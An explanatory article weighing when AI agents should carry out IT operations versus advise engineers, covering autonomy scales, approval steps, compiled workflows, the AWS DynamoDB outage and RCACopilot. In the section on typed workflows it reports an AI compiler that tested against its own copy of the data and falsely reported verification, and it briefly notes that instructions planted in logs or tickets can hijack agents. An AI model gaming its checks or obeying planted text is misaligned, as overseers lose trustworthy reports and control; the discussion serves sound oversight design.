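# When AI agents should carry out operational tasks rather than recommend steps to people

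## Scripts, advice and action: what has to be decided

Operational work keeps computer systems and business processes running after they are built. Engineers restart services that have stopped responding, change settings, restore lost data from backups and withdraw faulty software releases. Office staff do similar work when they reset a password, grant access to a shared folder or issue a refund under a standing policy. Much of this work is repetitive, but some problems occur at night while customers are waiting, and the person on call has to diagnose the problem before acting.

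Much of the work of running large software systems is finding out what has gone wrong. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed research on language models in IT operations, describe the work as detecting failures, diagnosing their causes and repairing them. It draws on measurements such as memory use and network delay, logs of events, and records of the path each request takes between services. The survey found that methods built on earlier kinds of machine learning mostly sorted incidents or recommended solutions, and left the repair to others. Language models can write commands and call other software, so organisations now have to decide whether the models should make the repair as well.

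### Who chooses the steps, and who carries them out

Arguments about automation often conflate two questions. One is whether an author chooses the steps beforehand or a model chooses them during the work. The other is whether a person or a machine carries them out.

Teams traditionally handle a known operational problem with a runbook, a written procedure that a person can follow. An engineer can also turn a runbook into a fixed script by writing every step and branch before it runs, so that no model chooses among them. A fixed script can still act differently from one run to the next, because it can contain conditions such as "if memory use is above 90 per cent, restart".

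An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses its next step from what it has just observed and carries it out using tools (software interfaces for reading data or issuing commands). Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, use the same criterion to distinguish agents from fixed pipelines. A fixed pipeline takes every incident along one path, while an agent goes back for more evidence when what it has is inconclusive. A pipeline can use many models without being an agent. In one system they survey, models with different roles vote on the cause of a failure, but they class it as a fixed workflow because the models work only on evidence the system supplies.

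An advisory AI diagnoses and recommends while a person carries out every change. It may well investigate as an agent, choosing its own queries and following them up, so "agent or adviser" is an imprecise way to describe the choice, which is about whether the AI or a person makes the changes.

In the two remaining arrangements, a model chooses the steps and a machine carries them out. They differ in when a person gives permission and how much that permission covers. With an approval step, the agent stops until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. Under bounded autonomy, the agent acts without asking, but only within a set of actions that people have approved in advance.

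| Arrangement | Who chooses the steps | Who permits a change | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook in a person's hands | Its author, beforehand | The person following it | A person |
| Fixed script | Its author, beforehand | Whoever put the script into service | A machine |
| Advisory AI | A model proposes, a person decides | The same person | A person |
| Agent with an approval step | A model, during the work | A person, for each proposed action | A machine |
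| Agent with bounded autonomy | A model, during the work | A person, once, for a whole set of actions | A machine |

A fixed script and an agent with bounded autonomy look much alike in the last two columns, because in both cases someone gave permission earlier and nobody is watching now. But the person who put the script into service could read every step it might take, while the person who approved the agent's set of actions had only the list and had to guess the order and circumstances in which the agent would use them.

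### One fault, four responses

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a payment service. A new release of the service keeps data ready in memory, in a cache with no size limit, and memory fills up. The program starts pausing to clear space, which slows payment calls. When the checkout system gets no answer in time, it resends its requests. The retries add traffic, which causes more delay. By the time the service misses its response-time target and an alert goes off, customers are abandoning their orders.

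A restart clears the cache from memory and reduces the delay until the same release fills the cache again. Only a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change, removes the cause. Even then, Zhao and colleagues count the service as recovered only when response times and work queues are acceptable again.

Suppose first that the company relies on a fixed script, written by an engineer two years ago, that restarts a payment server when its memory use stays above 90 per cent for five minutes. The script runs at ten past three, and payments speed up within a minute. It runs again at four and at ten to five. Each run follows the rule, but the fault remains until somebody notices the pattern. The engineer could have added a branch that rolls back any release less than a day old when memory use is high. That would have fixed this fault, but it would also have withdrawn a harmless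 release on a day when a sale caused the high memory use.

An advisory AI given the same alert compares the memory curve with the deployment records and finds that the climb began minutes after the release. It recommends a rollback, which is the right repair, but the rollback doesn't start until the engineer on call wakes up, reads the diagnosis, perhaps checks the curve, and issues the command.

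An agent with an approval step does the same investigation and also prepares the rollback, specifying the service it will affect and the version it will restore. It runs the rollback only if the engineer approves, then checks response times and queues. This may save only a few minutes compared with advice, since the slow part was waking the engineer, but the engineer now reviews a prepared change instead of putting one together.

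Under bounded autonomy, the agent can take approved actions without waking the engineer. Suppose the company lets it restart servers for this service, and roll back to the previous release if the new one has not changed the format of stored data. The agent restarts a server to buy time, traces the trouble to the release and confirms that the data format is unchanged. It rolls back a few servers, sees the delay fall there, and then rolls back the rest. If the release had changed the data format, the rollback would not have been approved and the agent would have had to wake someone. If the company had approved only restarts, the agent could have done no more to the service than the script did, even with a perfect diagnosis. The agent can also act on a wrong diagnosis if the action it leads to is approved, and that action would affect live customers just as quickly as a correct one.

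### Scales of automation and authority

The idea that machines can have different degrees of authority is much older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels of automation to counter the tendency at the time to describe systems as either automated or not, and did not intend the levels as guidance for designers.

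Most later writers cite a condensed version with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

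In the payment example, an adviser that recommends a rollback is at level 4 on this list, and an agent with an approval step is at level 5. An agent with bounded autonomy is at about level 7 for the actions in its set, if it reports what it did, and at level 5 for anything else. The restart script is also at level 7 if it writes a log entry, because the levels rank how much say the person keeps over a decision, regardless of whether someone wrote the steps in advance or a model generated them at the time.

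Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table and found distinctions that the short list had lost. Sheridan and Verplank treated selecting an action, approving it and starting it as separate functions, and drew arrows between the person's part and the computer's. Their table also covered only "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole jobs and whole teams.

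Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. Even the seemingly lesser task of fetching options can limit the choice, because whoever does it can leave some out, and a person with no other source then chooses from what remains. Similarly, if an AI adviser shows the engineer only the evidence against the new release, it has largely determined the decision that the engineer formally makes.

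*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The payment company could fully automate data collection and analysis while a person decided whether to roll back.

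For operations, Zhao and colleagues reduce the scale to five levels. They place a system by its authority level, the strongest thing it may do without a new human decision:

- L0, offline analytic: the system scores or ranks data that someone supplies.
- L1, copilot: it retrieves, explains and recommends.
- L2, read-only investigator: it chooses its own queries but can change nothing.
- L3, supervised operator: it prepares or executes a limited action that a person has explicitly approved.
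- L4, bounded closed loop: it detects, investigates and executes reversible actions that people have approved in advance.

Each higher level calls for more safeguards. At L3, a person should be able to preview the action, and there must be a way to roll it back. L4, which only two of the 22 audited systems reached, adds a trial on a small part of the service, checks on the result and a switch that stops the agent. The scale has no level for an agent free to do whatever it judges best.

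*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classifies agents by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time. A consultant gives direction and feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency stop. Under bounded autonomy, the payment engineer is an approver, and the agent doesn't need to contact them on a night when all goes well.

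The same number means different things on these scales. Level 4 is a single recommendation on the 1978 list, independent action within limits on Zhao and colleagues' scale, and the approver's level in the essay. A buyer learns very little from an advertisement for a "level 4" agent without knowing which scale the supplier means.

### Why authority has to be granted

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a better model does not necessarily move a system up any of these scales, because the developer can choose whether the agent must consult its user before every action, even when the model, tools and surroundings stay the same. A very capable agent can therefore be required to consult its user each time. If the task is narrow enough, even a weak agent can run unattended. The essay gives the example of an agent that has access only to a calculator and works through large volumes of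 sums in the background.

Zhao and colleagues make the same separation in their formal description of an agent. Let $d_t$ be the agent's decision at time $t$, which may be a query, a test, a call for human help, a decision to stop, or an action $a_t$ on the system. Any action must satisfy $a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}}$, the set of actions the agent may take without a new human decision. What the agent observes and knows affects which decision it makes but does not enlarge this set. Even if the agent is nearly certain that the payment release is to blame, it still has to ask before rolling it back if rollback is not in the set.

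One reason not to let an agent's authority grow with its confidence is that a repair can be unsafe even when the diagnosis is right. For example, rolling back a faulty release can damage data that the release has already converted. Whether it does depends on facts about the payment system that a stronger model does not change, such as how the company stores its data and whether anyone has tested the rollback. Another reason is that the mistake behind a wrong diagnosis may also make the model confident in it.

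An agent's capability is still evidence for deciding whether to let it act. No company should let an agent roll back releases if it usually misidentifies the release that caused the problem, and a company that limited every agent to giving advice, even those that performed well, would make repairs more slowly. But somebody has to weigh the evidence and grant permission for particular actions on particular systems.

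The limits of the grant also have to be enforced, because an agent with an administrator's password can do whatever the password allows, even if policy forbids it. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a user or agent only the permissions its task needs. Zhao and colleagues would give the model no access to credentials or general command lines, and would have separate software check each of the agent's calls against policy before it reaches the live system. Even a well-enforced approval step can provide less protection than it appears to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to produce a risky result, its risk is similar to that of an agent that needs no approval.

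People can withdraw the authority they grant an agent. Zhao and colleagues would do so when the agent starts attempting more actions that its evidence does not support, or when the data it depends on changes. The agent would go back to investigating live incidents without changing anything, and would regain its authority only after new tests on past incidents and on a small part of the live service.

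## The case for fixed scripts, including scripts made from agents' past work

A fixed script needs far fewer of these procedures for granting and withdrawing authority, because no model decides anything while it runs. The engineer who wrote the payment company's restart script could read it, test it on a spare server with false memory readings of 89 and 91 per cent, and know what it would do whenever it got the same readings. The company learns less from a successful test of an agent, which may respond differently the next time it receives the same alert.

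Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, measured this difference on a benchmark of 400 tasks, each of which requires choosing the right software function and inputs. They compared code that a language model had written in advance with a fresh model call for every request. Given identical inputs, the code always produced the same output, while the model did so 95 per cent of the time, even at the setting that minimises randomness. The code typically answered in 4.5 milliseconds and the model in about two seconds. For a million requests a month, they estimate a total cost of $555 for the code and $22,000 for the model, including $500 for servers in each case.

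A script is also harder for an attacker to manipulate. Someone who can write to a log or a support ticket can plant instructions there, and an agent that reads them may follow them, while a script that only searches for an error code will not. Before deploying a script, a company can check it with the usual software engineering tools, including security scanners and tests on old incidents.

Inspection depends on the code being readable. Trooskens and colleagues scored their model-written programs on a standard complexity measure that counts the independent paths through a program. The average was 23.8, compared with the 8 they give for human code. A reviewer with about three times as many paths to follow is more likely to miss a faulty one, so the argument from inspection is strongest for short scripts that a person wrote or could have written.

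### The surveys that Vivint's agents did not send

Some instructions are so simple that a company gains nothing by having a model carry them out. Vivint, a home-security company, uses Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, to support 2.5 million customers, according to The Tech Outlook. Vivint had told its agents to send customer surveys. Keenan reports in *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* that the company discovered the surveys weren't going out, although the instructions were clear. According to SightsIn Plus, Salesforce addressed this kind of problem with "deterministic triggers", rules outside the model that guarantee the survey goes out.

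Suppose the rule is to send a survey whenever a support case closes. A trigger only has to check one condition and doesn't need to understand the conversation. An agent has to remember the instruction at the end of a conversation that may have moved from a broken camera to a late payment, while also following its other instructions. Keenan reports that Agentforce customers saw models start to omit steps when given more than eight instructions. A missing survey produces no error message, so the omission can go unnoticed until someone counts the surveys.

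The evidence on Vivint is second-hand, and Keenan doesn't say how many surveys went missing. The models involved date from 2025, and current ones can probably keep track of more than eight instructions. But the argument also holds for a much better agent. Even if it sent 999 surveys out of 1,000, the trigger would be more reliable and cost less. The company does have to check which event sets off the trigger. If that event is the agent marking a case as closed, no survey goes out when the agent forgets to mark it, so the trigger should depend on something the agent doesn't control, such as the end of the call.

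In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that a Salesforce spokesperson denied the company was backtracking. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that models would still interpret what customers want and talk to them, while fixed logic carried out the steps that have to happen every time. Salesforce has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the software that adds the fixed logic, but the division of labour still seems right for surveys.

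Salesforce also found a case where a fixed rule made things worse, described in *The “Intern” in the Machine*. An internal service agent had begun recommending competitors' software to customers. The company added a rule against ever mentioning another company's product, and the agent became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The team then replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Following that instruction requires understanding why the customer is asking.

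### Where scripts break

Scripts have the same trouble with inputs that vary in ways their authors didn't foresee. In a second experiment, Trooskens and colleagues tried to extract key fields, such as the date and the total, from 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors. The layouts differed, and the scanned text was often poor. Code that only matched patterns in the text got 20.3 per cent of the fields right, and 10.1 per cent of the customer names. A model reading each invoice got 80.0 per cent of the fields right, as did code that fixed the order of the work and called a model to read the individual fields.

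A script that stops when something unexpected happens at least does no further harm. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) has a model turn a web task into a fixed list of browser actions. If the website changes and a button on the list no longer exists, the run halts. Chundru prefers this to an agent that carries on with a bad guess. He proposes that a model could then find the new button and repair the list, but the experiments don't test how well such repairs work. A halt does little harm when the script is collecting business listings, but if it stops a payment service at three in the morning, somebody has to take over.

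Other scripts don't stop. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automation at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, caused a major outage in October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its network addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for people to update by hand. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply those plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails.

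Late on 19 October the programs interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one in use, and began applying it to one record after another. It ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
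4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. Every address disappeared from the record, and no Enactor could apply another plan.

Programs began failing to find the database at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within an hour, but the records weren't all restored until 2:25 am, after people had stepped in to correct what the automation could not. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. When the database returned, this system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and the system queued still more. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies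 before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks kept taking working equipment out of service because the network settings of new servers hadn't arrived yet. Engineers stopped this by switching off the part of the automation that removed capacity. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 the next afternoon, more than 14 hours after it began.

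A reviewer would have found the check in the Enactor's code sensible, because the fault lay in the timing between copies. The claim that scripts repeat exactly therefore holds for one script given the same inputs, but several scripts changing the same records can act in an order that nobody has tested. The error also took effect across the whole region at once. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across machines) can remove when health checks fail.

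None of this shows that an AI agent would have done better. An agent can also act on an outdated reading, and may do so more often because it usually takes longer between checking and acting. Any machine that changes live systems should repeat its checks immediately before each change and limit how fast the change spreads. The recovery is better evidence against relying on scripts alone, because for part of the night the engineers had no procedure to follow and had to work out what to do.

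### How an agent's work becomes a script

An agent can investigate a problem that no script covers, but ordinarily it starts from nothing each time the problem returns. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes how a company can keep what the agent worked out. The method runs in a system for Microsoft's cloud network that handles tens of thousands of incidents a month. It takes the traces of successful runs, meaning the stored records of what the agent observed, decided and did, and turns them into compiled workflows, which are procedures that are mostly or wholly fixed. (Traces have another use as evidence of who did what.)

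Malik distinguishes three execution types. The costs are in tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers charge for the use of a model.

| Execution type | What the model does during a run | Tokens per run | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 3, agent-orchestrated | Investigates within a set scope, and waits for approval before changes | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 50% |
| Type 2, hybrid | Interprets, classifies or summarises at particular steps | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 90% |
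| Type 1, deterministic | Nothing | None | 100% |

Every new kind of incident starts at type 3. If the agent resolves it, software breaks the trace into an ordered list of tool calls, identifies which calls depend on earlier results, and finds the conditions the agent used to choose between paths. It replaces details such as device names and times with blanks to be filled in on the next run, and marks where a person had to give approval. A trace from the payment incident might yield a template that reads a given server's memory use, looks up the latest release, compares the two times, and asks for approval before rolling back.

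The template moves to type 2 after at least 10 successful runs, provided that at least 90 per cent of the runs took the same sequence of actions, there were no safety violations, and no one has recently overridden it. It must also pass tests that software generates from the successful traces. After the move, a rule replaces the model wherever it always gave the same classification, and a narrow prompt handles each step where the reasoning varied but the outcome was stable.

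For type 1, the workflow needs at least 50 successful hybrid runs, with the model's classifications at least 99 per cent consistent. The rules that replace the model must cover every variation seen so far in the inputs, the workflow must pass all its tests without the model, and a person must review the logic.

Each promotion also gives a workflow more authority. According to Malik, the main safeguard against a damaging action is human approval at type 3, an automatic check on the form of the action at type 2, and logic that people can verify in advance at type 1. Malik argues that each promotion makes a workflow safer. It does make the workflow more predictable, but a predictable workflow will also repeat any mistake it contains. The criteria require human review only for the second promotion, so a workflow could apparently reach type 2 without anyone having read it.

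Promotion can be reversed. At Microsoft, a firmware (built-in software) update on some network equipment changed the format of a command's output, and a type 1 workflow could no longer read it. The system automatically moved the workflow back to type 2, where a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

At launch, essentially all runs were type 3, relying on the agent throughout. Eight months later, about 45 per cent were deterministic, 30 per cent were hybrid and 25 per cent were still type 3. The agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70 per cent, so the total bill fell by about 40 per cent even though the number of incidents roughly doubled. The fall in cost per incident can be expected from the token figures alone. If a quarter of runs cost the full amount, 30 per cent cost a tenth of it and the rest cost nothing, the average run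 costs 28 per cent of what it did.

Malik also reports that the time to resolve incidents fell from hours to minutes and that fewer than 5 per cent of repairs were false positives, with no impact visible to customers. It is hard to know how much the compiled workflows contributed, because the results come from one organisation and there was no comparable group of incidents handled without promotion. Improvements in the models or the network could also have contributed. The incidents that became scripts were the ones that recurred often and always had the same solution, and those were probably the easiest to begin with.

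### Which steps still need a model

A finer division comes from García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*. They sort the steps of a task by the range of answers that each step can produce:

- An EXECUTE step runs code or calls a tool. It never uses a model.
- A DECIDE step asks a model one question with a limited set of answers, such as a choice from a list or a probability. If the answer falls outside the set, the run fails.
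- A GENERATE step asks a model for something open-ended, such as a message to a customer. The software can check the form of the result but not much else.

Free text never determines which step comes next. In the payment incident, a compiled workflow could use EXECUTE steps to fetch the memory curve and the release history, a DECIDE step to choose between a faulty release and heavy traffic as the cause, and a GENERATE step to write the incident report. Before the workflow ran, the engineer could count the model calls and see what would follow each possible answer.

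García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the idea on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps with data for about a hundred invented users. They chose three kinds of request: following the artists in a genre with enough followers, moving an alarm and disabling the others, and removing songs by release year. An agent using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first carried out the tasks. A second agent using the same model then compiled the first agent's successful traces into workflows, given no other description of the tasks.

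On 30 instances that the compiler had not been given, the workflows succeeded every time and the original agent succeeded 29 times. The median workflow run cost $0.000023 and took 0.6 seconds, compared with $0.002276 and 46 seconds for the agent, which made it 98 times cheaper and about 76 times faster. The workflow for songs used no model. When García-Carrasco and colleagues gave the DECIDE questions to a large general model instead of a small specialised one, the cost rose sevenfold but was still a twentieth of the agent's. So nearly all of the saving came from removing the agent's long series of model calls, each of which reprocessed the earlier context.

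Workflows compiled from three traces solved all ten new instances for artists, alarms and songs. Those compiled from a single trace also solved all ten for artists, but only four for alarms and two for songs. A single trace didn't show which details would change, so the compiler treated "earlier" or a particular phrasing as part of the procedure.

These new instances had different users and data, but every form of request had already appeared in a trace. The experiment therefore shows that compiled workflows can handle new data, but not how well they handle new kinds of request. García-Carrasco and colleagues also did not compare the workflows with a conventional handwritten script. A competent programmer might well have matched the songs workflow, since it ended up as ordinary code.

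Their early attempts also show how a workflow can pass its tests without working. One compiler built its own copy of the artists it had seen in the traces, ran the workflow against that copy and reported that it had verified the result. Another workflow made every change correctly but never signaled to the system that the task was complete. The researchers had to add rules to the compiler's instructions to prevent both mistakes. The tests in Malik's system could miss similar mistakes if they contain only what the earlier traces contained.

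### When compiling pays for itself

Let $C$ be the cost of producing the traces and compiling them, $a$ the cost of an agent run and $r$ the cost of a workflow run. After $n$ runs the agent has cost $na$ and the workflow $C + nr$. The two are equal at

$$n^{*} = \frac{C}{a - r},$$

the compilation cost divided by the saving per run. For the songs, $C$ was $0.126, $a$ was $0.0041 and $r$ was zero, so the workflow paid for itself after 31 runs. The alarms took 41 runs and the artists 50. A request that comes up only a handful of times is cheaper to leave to the agent. The same threshold applies after every change that forces a new compilation, so a workflow that lasts only 20 runs before the website or the firmware changes may never pay for itself.

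The calculation leaves out people's time. Suppose an engineer whose time costs $60 an hour spends an hour reviewing the artists workflow. The workflow saves about a fifth of a cent per run, so the review alone raises the threshold to about 27,000 runs. The review is easy to justify when the agent is more expensive. Chundru estimates that an agent would cost $150 to repeat a five-step web task 500 times without caching, or 30 cents a run, so an hour's review would pay for itself after about 200 runs. Trooskens and colleagues put the fall in model prices at roughly tenfold a year. This lowers both $a$ and the model's share of $C$ but not the cost of the engineer's hour, so the cost of review becomes harder to recover.

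Failures can matter even more than review. If a failed run costs $10 to fix, the artists workflow loses its cost advantage over the agent with one extra failure in every 4,500 runs. For most operational work, saving on model calls is therefore a weaker reason to compile than speed and predictability, unless volumes are very large or the agent is expensive.

### Two other ways to divide the work

Trooskens and colleagues start from a written specification instead of an agent's traces. A model writes short pieces of business logic that fit into tested templates. The result must pass four checks before anyone can use it: a security scan, a syntax and type check, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison with known correct answers. In the benchmark of 400 tasks, 96 per cent of the programs passed. The other 16 ran without errors but gave wrong answers, and only the comparison with correct answers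 caught them.

Generating the code took 9,600 tokens and each direct model call took 552, so the break-even point is about 17 requests. This figure isn't comparable with the 31 to 50 runs in AppWorld, because it is measured in tokens against a single model call, while the AppWorld range is measured in dollars against an agent that made about ten calls per task, and includes the cost of the traces. Writing a specification also takes work, since somebody must already understand the procedure well enough to write it down and provide examples of correct results. Traces are more useful when nobody has done that.

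For work that mixes rules with judgement, Trooskens and colleagues limit the model to one narrow step. In their example, a health insurer decides whether to cover a diabetes drug. A model extracts a few facts from the patient's notes, such as the diagnosis and body mass index. Code then applies the insurer's rule to those facts, and sends the case to a person if a blood-sugar reading is implausible. If the model extracts a wrong but plausible value, the rule will still produce a wrong decision, and a reviewer would have to check the notes to find the error.

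*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform at Tencent that leaves more decisions to the model. The platform maintains the systems that recommend products to users in three lines of business, and its principle is "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines". People have written 29 procedures for jobs such as building a training sample or measuring an experiment. A model reads a request in the company chat and chooses a procedure, and fixed software carries out the standard pipeline. If a training job fails, a model reads the logs and suggests new settings, which a person must approve before the job runs again.

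The platform's tools ran 1,624 times over 78 days, and 78.6 per cent of the runs succeeded. Ao and colleagues raise this to about 83.7 per cent by counting as successes the runs that correctly reported that data was not yet ready. Training jobs succeeded 59.2 per cent of the time. These figures are weak evidence of whether the model chose the right procedures, because a job can fail for lack of computing resources even when the model chose well. Ao and colleagues recall that setting up a new line of business took about 14 days before the platform and 3 days with it, on two of the three lines, but they have no controlled baseline. Test users ran the approval process only 16 times in a pilot, and 9 of those runs finished.

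A team at Tencent did something similar to Malik's method by hand. A fault in a data table had been duplicating training records, and finding it took an eleven-step investigation. The team then wrote up those steps as a reusable procedure, which two other lines of business have since used. This may be a realistic way to start for an organisation with too few incidents to supply a promotion system with enough traces.

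### Are 10 or 50 successful runs enough?

The counts in Malik's criteria provide less assurance than they may seem to. Suppose that every run so far has succeeded, which is the best evidence a given number of runs can supply, and that each run fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

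$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

García-Carrasco and colleagues make the same point about their own results: ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent. Most promoted workflows may do much better than the bound, which is not an estimate of how often they fail. But a workflow that fails on average once in every 50 runs still has a 36 per cent chance of completing 50 runs without a failure, so if a company puts many such workflows forward for promotion, a good number will pass. The requirement of 99 per cent consistency has the same weakness. If the model makes one classification per run, a single disagreement in 50 runs lowers consistency to 98 per cent, so at the minimum count of 50 the rule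 only requires that there be no disagreements.

Operational runs are rarely independent either. The company may learn little more from ten restarts in one night, on the same equipment with the same fault, than from one. It would learn more from runs spread over different devices, software versions and levels of traffic.

The runs also test only the workflow as it was before promotion. Fifty successes show that a hybrid workflow works, but promotion to a deterministic version replaces the model with new rules. In AppWorld, the compiler used only traces from successful runs, yet the workflow for songs that it compiled from a single trace failed eight times out of ten.

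Malik's tests and the human review at the second promotion address part of this. Demotion limits the damage from a premature promotion if the system detects the failure. The firmware change was easy to detect because the workflow could not read the output at all. A workflow that misreads the output and finishes normally might go undetected for months, as the missing surveys could have. Automatic demotion therefore needs a separate check that the repair had its intended effect.

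The number of runs should depend on what a failure would do. Ten varied runs may be enough for a restart that is harmless even when unnecessary, but fifty would be far too few for a script that can empty the DNS record of a database that other services depend on. A rare incident might take years to recur 300 times, so the company has to either keep the approval step or rely on reading the code and testing it under deliberately difficult conditions, such as long delays and two copies running at once.

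## The case for AI that advises while people act

For incidents that no script covers, a company can let an AI investigate and recommend changes, and leave engineers to make them. Most language-model systems in operations research make no changes themselves. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, and another six choose their own queries but change nothing.

One reason to have AI only advise is that people know things the system has no access to. The engineer on call may have heard at lunch that the payments team is halfway through converting customer data, which would make a rollback dangerous, but this may not be written down anywhere. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more serious example. In 1980 computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and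 bomber crews rushed to their stations. People exposed the false alarm by checking one warning system against another.

Supporters of advice also point out that a wrong recommendation does nothing until someone follows it. If the AI blames the wrong release, the engineer can look at the memory curve and disagree, and the service loses only a few minutes. A person also remains responsible, because the engineer who issues the command can explain it afterwards and has a reason to think before issuing it. Engineers who keep making repairs should still be able to make them when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

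These reasons depend on one another. An engineer can stop a wrong recommendation only by recognising it, which takes context and skill. It seems unfair to hold engineers responsible for mistakes they could not have seen.

### How RCACopilot divides the work

In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe RCACopilot, an advisory system they tested on Microsoft's email service, which delivers about 150 billion messages a day.

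The first half of the system is a fixed script. For each type of alert, engineers write a "handler", a branching list of steps for collecting evidence. A step can query a data source, narrow the search from a group of servers to a single machine, or suggest a remedy such as a restart. The model does not affect what the handler collects.

In one incident, connections to a server were failing because the machine had run out of ports. The alert showed only the failures, and the error log showed that the system could not find the host, which looked like a DNS fault. But the handler had also counted the machine's open network sockets and found that a single process held 14,923 of the 15,276 sockets of one kind.

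The second half uses a language model:

1. The model condenses the evidence into about 120 words.
2. Software finds the five most similar past incidents, each with a different kind of cause.
3. The model reads the summaries of those five, picks the one most likely to share a cause with the new incident, and explains its choice. It can also answer that the incident is of a new kind.
4. An engineer reviews the answer, decides what to do and does it.

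The search in step 2 favours recent incidents:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+d(a,b)}\; e^{-\alpha\,|T(a)-T(b)|}$$

Here $d$ measures how much the evidence from incidents $a$ and $b$ differs, $T$ is an incident's date, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If $T$ is in days, an incident from ten days ago gets 5 per cent of the weight of an equally similar one from today. Chen and colleagues chose this form because about 94 per cent of recurring incidents came back within 20 days.

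The evaluation used 653 incidents from one year, with a quarter of them held back for testing. With GPT-4, RCACopilot named the right category of cause 76.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4 scored 2.6 per cent when given no past incidents, probably because it had no access to the engineers' own names for the categories. RCACopilot did worse on rare causes, so it scored only 0.533 out of 1 on a measure that gives every category equal weight. That matters because a quarter of the year's incidents were the first of their kind, and the engineers had no troubleshooting guide for those.

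An inexact diagnosis can still help a person. RCACopilot labelled one unfamiliar incident "I/O Bottleneck", meaning that the machines were struggling to read and write data. Engineers later found that a disk was full. An engineer who read RCACopilot's explanation would probably have checked the disks, but an agent that responded by moving traffic elsewhere might have left the disk full.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably score higher. The larger gap in the evidence is about use in practice. For over four years, more than 30 Microsoft teams had relied on the half of RCACopilot that collects data, but the half that diagnoses incidents had only recently reached the email team. Zhao and colleagues warn that a data collector's success in production does not show that diagnoses tested on old incidents will work there too. Chen and colleagues report that most engineers who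 gave feedback were satisfied and that RCACopilot saves engineers significant time, from collecting evidence to making repairs. They do not report how much time it saves or how often engineers followed a wrong diagnosis.

At the measured accuracy, about 23 in 100 recommendations would be wrong. When the AI only advises, a wrong recommendation wastes some of the engineer's time if the engineer notices the error, and leads to a wrong repair if not. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes engineers less likely to notice.

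The argument from context also has limits. A handler collects only what its author thought of, so an engineer will often have more information than RCACopilot. But that advantage shrinks as companies connect AI systems to team chats and change calendars. If the payments team records its data conversion where the AI can read it, the AI will have that information as well as the engineer. An engineer woken at three in the morning may also know very little. Chen and colleagues describe engineers searching through too many guides, some of them out of date.

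### The argument over "tool AI"

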